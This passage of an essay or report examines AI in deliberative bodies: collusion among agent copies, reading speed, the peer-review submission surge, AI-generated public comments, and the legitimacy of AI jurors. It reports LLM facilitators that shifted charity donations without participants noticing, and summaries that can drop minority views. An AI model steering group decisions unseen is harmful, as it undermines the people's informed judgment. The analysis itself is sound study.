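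The main drawback of such tests is false accusations, because honest people with similar views also vote together. A group of 101 has 5,050 pairs of members, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs would flag about 50 of them. A flag can justify asking who operates the two agents, but not expelling anyone. If the agents turn out to be copies of one model, the organiser can count them as one vote without proving that anyone meant to cheat.

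## Speed and volume

A group can lose control of its decision, even without collusion, because its members can't keep up with the reading. Human procedures use time to prevent this. The citizens' assemblies and similar processes in the OECD report spread fewer than four meeting days over about six and a half weeks. Between meetings, members can finish the reading, think a question over, ask somebody they trust and come back with an objection. The AAAI-26 instructions gave human reviewers from 12 August to 1 September to write their first reviews.

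Organisers rarely had to protect these gaps, because people write more slowly than they read. AI can change this in two ways. Agents inside a group can get so far ahead of the people that whoever sets the agents' pace controls the discussion. People outside the group can use AI to send so many papers or comments that the group can't give any of them proper attention.

### Twenty rounds in a few minutes

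Suppose the five AI agents on the hospital panel discuss the evidence in writing, each posting one 300-word message per round. In the contest with elite debaters, AI persuaders wrote replies of about that length in under a second. Twenty rounds would come to 30,000 words, which the agents could write in a few minutes, while a person reading 240 words a minute would need just over two hours to read them. If that person spotted a mistake in the second round, 18 later rounds would already build on that round. The agents could quickly redo those 18 rounds, but the seven people would have to read them all again.

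Whoever starts the rounds and calls the vote therefore has much of a chairperson's power. If the vote comes before people have finished reading, they have to rely on a summary or on what the agents tell them. Human groups have a milder version of this problem when some members arrive better prepared than others.

AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed, which is indirect evidence that pace matters. But they changed both together, so the result doesn't show the effect of speed alone. Each listener was also alone with one speaker rather than in a group. A direct test would give several mixed panels the same messages, including an early one with a planted error. Half of the panels would start the next round at once, and the others would wait until everyone had finished reading. Researchers could then count how many panels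 corrected the error before voting.

### Summaries that members approve unread

A summary is the obvious remedy for a long record, and AAAI-26 planned to add an AI-written one at the end of each discussion among reviewers. But requiring members to approve a summary doesn't guarantee that they check it or even read it. Authors may fail to check even their own papers, which they have more reason to read than a panel member has to read the minutes. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to the conference ICLR 2027 that still contained blanks or instructions to replace invented results with real ones. Shah cautions that this doesn't establish that AI was involved, and the 20 papers are a tiny share of all submissions.

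Members can check a summary without reading the whole record if each statement in it cites a passage in the transcript. Suppose 5% of the statements are false. If twelve members each check five statements chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false statement, however long the record is. This method can't find omissions. To find those, members would have to pick random passages of the transcript and check whether the summary covers them.

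Another option is to have speakers check the summary while they still remember what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that transcribes small-group conversations and produces an analysis before people leave, so that they can challenge and refine it. The company says it has handled almost 3,000 projects in two years, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes participants catch.

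### Twice as many papers

Peer review has the best figures on volume. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that its committee tripled to 28,000 people. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the conference's programme chairs, gives figures of more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 papers. On any of these counts, the organisers had to find reviewers for thousands more papers than the year before.

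If 100 reviewers write three reviews each, they can give 100 papers three reviews each. With 200 papers, the average falls to 1.5 reviews per paper. To get back to three, each reviewer has to write six reviews, or the organisers have to find another 100 reviewers.

AAAI-26 recruited more than enough people by this arithmetic. Its committee grew faster than its submissions, so the ratio rose from roughly 0.6 members per paper to almost one. Biswas and colleagues write that they had to recruit from an ever wider and possibly less experienced pool. Jenkins and Taylor did not fully anticipate the volume of email. The submissions had around 70,000 different authors, and the same questions often arrived thousands of times.

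Other conferences could not recruit as quickly. Papers on language technology go through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, in which three reviewers read each paper and an area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs their reports. Reviewing takes about three months, according to Reiter's *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (2026). ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 10,518 submissions in January and 17,087 in May. At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. The number of area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424.

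The table compares this growth with the figures for ICLR and NeurIPS, which come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) and ICLR's 2026 fact sheet.

| Period | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | +60% | +105% | +32% |
| NeurIPS, 2024 to 2025 | +38% | +50% | +19% |
| ICLR, 2025 to 2026 | +68% | +18% | +99% |
| ACL Rolling Review, January to May 2026 | +62% | +23% | +1% |

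These counts of names on a list don't measure expertise or hours worked. Even so, recruiting reviewers doesn't help much if the people who weigh their reports can't keep up. ICLR could face a far larger shortfall for 2027, when submissions looked likely to exceed 60,000. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews for the previous conference, which would be only about 1.3 per paper for 60,000 papers.

ACL Rolling Review responded by accepting less qualified reviewers and requiring authors with several submissions to review more. Its organisers acknowledged that this might lower review quality. They could not reduce anyone's compulsory reviewing load, so they let overburdened authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

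### How much of the surge is due to AI

AI explains only part of the growth in papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of authors. ICLR's organisers say in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that much of the increase came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by summer 2026, but finds less dramatic growth in journal and conference submissions.

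AI may contribute to growth in the number of authors, because it makes a first paper easier for newcomers to write. Newcomers add papers immediately but usually can't review until they have published. When Li and colleagues simulated a field growing from 500 to 2,000 researchers, the share qualified to review fell from 74% to 55% at the peak of the surge, then recovered to 68%. Such a shortage could ease once growth slows. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its economic model, reviewers volunteer according to how much their time contributes to science, so some may withdraw as AI makes papers easier to produce. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge can fall even if editors make the best possible decisions.

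### Limiting papers or reading less of each

ICLR now limits every author to 20 submissions. Authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, and ICLR accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of papers by committee members. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv has also decided to cap individual submissions. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv may also suspend authors for a year if a paper contains unchecked LLM output, such as references to nonexistent papers.

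Limits on the number of submissions may not save much time. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated ICLR's rule for new authors and found that it blocked 3.6% of papers. The newest authors made up 29% of the simulated researchers and led 76% of the blocked papers, even though they were as able as the others. Limiting each lead author to two papers saved 24% of the reviewing hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

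One proposal would change what reviewers read. An AI check would first screen out the weakest fifth of papers. For each remaining paper, AI would draft a short summary, which its authors would correct and approve. Twenty researchers would each rank that summary against nine others, spending about six minutes per summary, and only the top 300 of every 1,000 papers would get three full reviews. Expert time per submission would fall from 6 hours to 3.4. In simulation, the process accepted 95.5% of papers whose true rank was between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under current rules.

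Those results assume that a reader can judge a paper's quality as well from six minutes with a summary as from a full two-hour review. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the advantage remains even when their assumptions are off by a lot. But their model assumes that each reader errs independently, whereas all twenty readers would see the same summary. If a paper's authors approved a draft summary that overstated their result, it could mislead all twenty in the same direction. Full reviews would catch the exaggeration in a paper that reached the final stage, but they couldn't bring back the honest paper it had displaced. The AI check also needs a fixed rejection rate. When Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers without one, four of the models accepted nearly every paper.

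### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

Agencies that ask for public comments face the same limit on attention. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of southern California, voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, found that more than 20,000 comments against the proposal came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters to officials. Most agenda items get a handful of comments. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

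Staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. The agency reasonably drew no firm conclusion, because even if the five were a random sample, the share of comments sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In March 2026, CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* reported that state legislators had asked for an investigation.

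AI's role in this campaign remains unclear. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, and many of the comments may therefore be genuine. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost.

The consultant behind the campaign defended it as an easy way for people to voice their concerns. That defence holds for anyone who read and approved their letter, even if AI drafted it, but not for someone who never knew a letter was sent in their name. An agency should therefore check whether the sender agreed to the comment, which is also easier to find out than whether AI wrote it. With replies from 400 randomly chosen senders, an agency could estimate the share of unauthorised comments to within about 5 percentage points,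 whether it received 20,000 comments or two million. The estimate would be less reliable if many of those chosen didn't reply.

Sampling is a poor way to find the one comment that points out something the agency missed. An official with ten hours to read 20,000 comments would have 1.8 seconds for each. AI could group similar comments and pick out unusual ones, but staff would then need to check random comments from each group for sorting errors.

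### Pauses and checkpoints

Some conferences now control when people see an AI's contribution. At AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, human reviewers write their first reviews without seeing the AI review. They see it only in the discussion phase, along with the authors' response. AAAI (2026) uses a similar order for human reviews at AAAI-27. Three reviewers read each paper first, and the reviewers added in the second phase can't see the earlier reports until they submit their own. The process takes four months from full paper to final decision.

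Because these are rules rather than experiments, they don't show how much a delay improves decisions. A conference could test this by releasing the AI review immediately for a random half of its papers and later for the rest, then comparing how often reviewers repeat the AI's errors in each half.

A pause also has to leave people enough time to read. Even over three weeks, a reviewer with five papers at two hours each has to find ten free hours. For a panel with AI members, it would be simpler to limit the words per round to what people can read before the next session. The organiser also has to decide what happens if somebody doesn't respond. Starting the next round automatically treats silence as consent, while waiting for everyone lets one absent member block the group. Requiring confirmation from most of the human members would avoid both problems, provided anyone who catches up later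 can reopen a point.

### When saved time returns to deliberation

Fast AI drafting, transcription and translation could give people more time to talk to each other. They could also let an assembly hear from people who don't speak its language or can't attend, and AI delegates might do this too. But these benefits depend on what the AI's work replaces. At AAAI-26, the AI reviews didn't replace any human ones, so committee members had an extra review to read for each paper, and it was often longer than they wanted. The limited LLM use that Kim and colleagues studied at ICML also made reviews longer without changing decisions much.

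Extra length takes up every reader's time. Suppose an AI writes the minutes of a meeting and saves a secretary two hours, but its minutes are 1,200 words longer. If twelve members each spend five more minutes reading, they spend an hour in total, which is half the time saved. If the members also have to correct mistakes, the saving may disappear.

The process that Arbuzov and colleagues propose would save 2.6 hours of expert time per submission, or about 2.1 hours after subtracting the half hour authors spend correcting the summary. Reviewers could use those hours to discuss borderline papers, or the conference could use them to handle more submissions. If it handles more submissions, reviewers get no extra time for deliberation, and authors whose papers fail at the summary stage lose the written review they now get. Organisers of an assembly face a similar choice if software takes over the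 note-taking. They could keep the planned meeting days and give members the freed hours for discussion, or they could shorten the event.

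## Legitimacy: whether people accept the result and whether they should

Even a deliberation with plenty of time can produce a result that the public rejects, or one that it accepts without good reason. Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept decisions in which AI took part, but determining whether they should accept them also requires argument.

### What people expect

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and then tested what 1,850 Germans expected of deliberation that uses AI. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The study randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected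 the deliberation to be.

Assigning a task to AI lowered respondents' interest by 0.30 points and the quality they expected by 0.29. Both effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Respondents were most hesitant about letting AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

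Reactions varied widely around this average. Concern about the risks of AI increased the penalty, while belief in its benefits and a tendency to see it as humanlike reduced it. According to the study's estimates, someone whose views on all three were one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average would be 0.12 points more interested in the AI version, while someone equally unfavourable would be 0.72 points less interested. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

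A mini-public could end up biased if people who distrust AI discard the invitation. Organisers could ask volunteers about their attitudes to AI and use the answers to balance the group, though they would still miss sceptics who never reply.

In February 2025, the respondents reacted to a description, without having to spend time deliberating. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable, but point out that most people have no such experience when they decide whether to take part.

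### What participants think afterwards

People who have taken part are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that in surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But participants can't always tell how an AI system has affected their group.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations between charities. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people took part in three rounds, each with a five-minute text discussion. One round had no facilitator, one had an LLM that summarised the discussion, and one had an LLM that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons.

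The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred to have a facilitator. Many said it made sure everyone was heard. However, messages were no more evenly divided among the members than without a facilitator, and each group's members wrote about 14 messages per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, since a summary can draw attention to a quiet member's proposal even if that member doesn't write more.

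The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the LLM that stepped in and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Participants reported more trust in the process with both facilitators, but their trust can't justify an influence they didn't know about. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and a human facilitator might have shifted the money too.

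Satisfaction is also a poor guide because people can mistake agreement for neutrality. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. An organiser who chose a moderator by its ratings might therefore choose the one whose bias most participants share.

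People who lose are less likely to accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) showed 181 people decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences related to the policies, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. Using the display increased people's trust, their understanding of others' views, and how legitimate they thought the decision was.

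Learning why others wanted a policy can be a good reason to accept losing. But an organiser could use moving stories to win acceptance for an unfair decision. Researchers could test this by showing people the same stories with fair and unfair decisions. If the stories raised acceptance equally for both, they would be making people more compliant without helping them judge the decision.

### AI as moderator or member

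No experiment seems to have directly compared acceptance of an AI moderator with acceptance of an AI member. The nearest evidence comes from public administration. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people considered AI decision-making less legitimate than human decision-making. They objected less when AI supported a human decision-maker, and consistently considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. An AI member with one vote among many falls somewhere between supporting a human decision-maker and deciding alone.

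In *AI Participants in Democracy*, Asenbaum and Savini put a humanoid robot called Pepper into six discussion groups with four people each. Pepper ran on generative AI and argued for a view of its own. They then held 24 interviews about how people related to it. Interviews can reveal reactions that a questionnaire would miss, but the robot didn't moderate any of the groups, so the study can't show whether people would accept it more readily as a participant or as a moderator.

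### The case against a seat for AI

One objection to AI members is that they don't have to live with the decision. If an assembly votes to close a maternity ward, some of its human members may later need that ward. Carnegie Council warns that deliberation by AI agents alone could take away people's agency in shaping the society they live in. Giving AI some of the seats would have the same effect to a lesser degree.

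The best reply is that courts exclude jurors who have a personal stake in the case, so distance from the outcome can be an advantage. But jurors still live under the criminal law they apply, and any of them could be accused of breaking it. The objection is therefore strongest for decisions about shared rules and services, and weak when a panel only has to find an error in a proof.

Another objection is that citizens can't hold AI members accountable. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly objects that private companies decide which voices AI support tools surface and what counts as relevant, without a democratic mandate. A company would have even more power if its model could vote.

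Human members aren't very accountable either. Jurors deliberate in secret and normally give no reasons, and voters can't remove a member of a citizens' assembly. An AI member could leave a fuller record than any juror, but a record only helps if someone is held responsible for what it contains. A juror who takes a bribe can go to prison. For an AI member, the law would have to hold the operator or developer responsible, which would make the seat look more like a company's than a citizen's.

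A third objection concerns equality. Enríquez and colleagues want to prevent any "individual, bot, or elite group" from dominating discussion, and to prevent machines from taking over the responsibilities of citizenship. If AI agents fill five of an assembly's twelve seats, every citizen's chance of being drawn falls by 42%, and a company that runs all five agents controls 42% of the votes.

Expert panels also exclude most citizens, but few people object to chemists assessing chemicals. Seats on these panels depend on knowledge, so an AI system that demonstrably had it might qualify for one. Citizens hold seats on juries and assemblies as equals, so knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share of them.

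### A jury of peers

The accused also have a right to a jury. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees "an impartial jury" in criminal prosecutions, and the Supreme Court has held that courts must draw juries from a fair cross-section of the community. This right puts fellow citizens between the defendant and the government, which employs both the prosecutor and the judge.

Joseph Kennedy framed the mock trial at UNC School of Law around four values: accuracy, freedom from bias, efficiency and legitimacy. An AI jury could do better than people on the first three and still lack legitimacy. Eisha Jain, the law professor who doubted that AI would consider jury nullification, regards nullification as a democratic check on government power. Someone who controlled the AI jurors could remove that check by instructing them never to acquit against the evidence.

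The defendant in the script was a Black student at a school where 10% of students were Black. Human juries have often treated Black defendants unjustly, so defenders of AI jurors could argue that a demonstrably less biased jury would protect such a defendant better. This is a serious argument, because a right to be judged by prejudiced neighbours is worth little. It supports using AI to look for bias in a verdict or in the selection of jurors, but it doesn't establish that AI should replace the jurors, since a court could set aside a biased conviction and order a new trial.

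Defendants can often give up their right to a jury and have a judge decide alone, so perhaps they should be free to choose an AI jury too. Consent would remove part of the objection, but a defendant doesn't have much of a choice if the wait in jail is months for a human jury and a few days for an AI one. Choosing a judge is also different because a judge holds a public office and can be removed for misconduct.

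### How AI could make citizens more equal

Excluding AI would preserve existing inequalities. Enríquez and colleagues note that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over working parents, shift workers and people who speak the language less well. Translation, plain-language explanations and help with wording would let more people in these disadvantaged groups take part on equal terms. In one experiment they describe, an LLM suggested ways to rephrase messages between political opponents, which improved mutual understanding without changing people's views on policy. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediators save work for organisers but not for participants, whereas AI delegates could save participants work as well.

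The main reply is that AI may misrepresent the people it is supposed to include. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could put these in a general category such as "community impact" or leave them out. An auditor who read 150 random comments would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 200, but might not recognise its importance. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the software categorised their own contributions and letting them correct the draft summary before officials receive it, so that the people most likely to notice an omission can report it.

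AI can also add to a discussion without having a vote. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. An assembly could therefore make an AI a witness or adviser instead of a voting member and still get much of the benefit of its knowledge. The assembly would give up any accuracy the AI's vote might add, though that vote may not add any on questions of value.

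### Authorisation and the power to overrule

Another argument for using AI is that a decision can get its legitimacy from the people who authorise the process and can overrule it, so not every part of the process has to be human. Many places settle tied elections by drawing lots, although a lot has no stake in the result and can't be held accountable. Both candidates have reason to accept the draw because the law set the method in advance and gave them equal chances. The draw is legitimate, but it isn't a reliable way to find the better candidate.

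Unlike a lottery, an AI model has leanings, and whoever trains or instructs it can change them. To authorise a process fairly, people therefore need to know who controls the model and how it tends to answer.

A procedure can also be reliable without being legitimate. Suppose a simulation of the electorate has predicted ten referendums to within one percentage point, and the government cancels the eleventh and adopts the predicted result. The prediction probably matches what voters would have chosen, but they didn't get to vote. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns governments not to treat simulations as a substitute for their duty to involve citizens. It allows for special uses, such as representing future generations, who can't speak for themselves.

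People's power to overrule the AI matters only if they have time to read its output and are willing to question it. The OECD warns that officials may accept AI output without scrutiny because they think it is neutral. Organisers could test for this by planting a few errors in practice reports and counting how many the members catch.

A legislature could pass a law allowing AI jurors, but majority support wouldn't be enough to justify it, because the right to a jury exists partly to protect defendants whom the majority dislikes.

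Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that LLMs should be kept out of formal democratic decisions but can improve the informal discussion around them. Enríquez and colleagues adopt this division. It clearly rules out an AI vote in a legislature. How it applies to an AI summary of a public consultation is less clear, because officials make the decision but may read only the summary.

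### Where institutions draw the line

In 2026 the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. The foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) counts them by task.

| AI's task | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and summarising contributions | 15 | Cambridge, UK, analysed comments on neighbourhood design |
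| Answering questions as a virtual assistant | 9 | Bogotá's chatbot guides residents through a participation platform |
| Translating | 8 | The Conference on the Future of Europe took contributions in 24 languages |
| Facilitating discussions | 4 | 514 Chileans discussed policy on Stanford's platform |
| Five other kinds of task | 14 | A New York group visualised possible floods |

OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes AI as support for practitioners and participants, not a replacement for them. None of its nine categories covers AI members who vote. It mentions AI delegates as a future possibility, but finds very few uses of agents so far. Of its 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. The cases come from desk research, so the counts don't show how common each use is worldwide.

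An assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, followed this division of labour in late 2024. The organisers sent letters to 12,500 residents and selected 30 of them to match the local population. AI transcribed the discussions and helped the facilitators make sense of them. The 30 residents deliberated over two weekends and adopted 23 recommendations, each with more than 77% approval.

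Analysing and summarising contributions was the most common use in the study, but also one of the uses German respondents were most hesitant about. Tests of Consult, a British government tool for analysing consultations, suggest one reason for caution. The tool identified themes well and sped up the work, but it had difficulty detecting when a theme was missing, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps.

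Bertelsmann Stiftung says that good participation will always need human oversight, accountability and a way to contest outcomes. Weinberg doubts that public bodies can provide these yet. Many lack the staff to audit the tools they buy, and they often waive their right to inspect the algorithms. There is also no established international standard for AI tools in deliberation. Weinberg proposes independently testing whether each tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and banning those that fail from public use.
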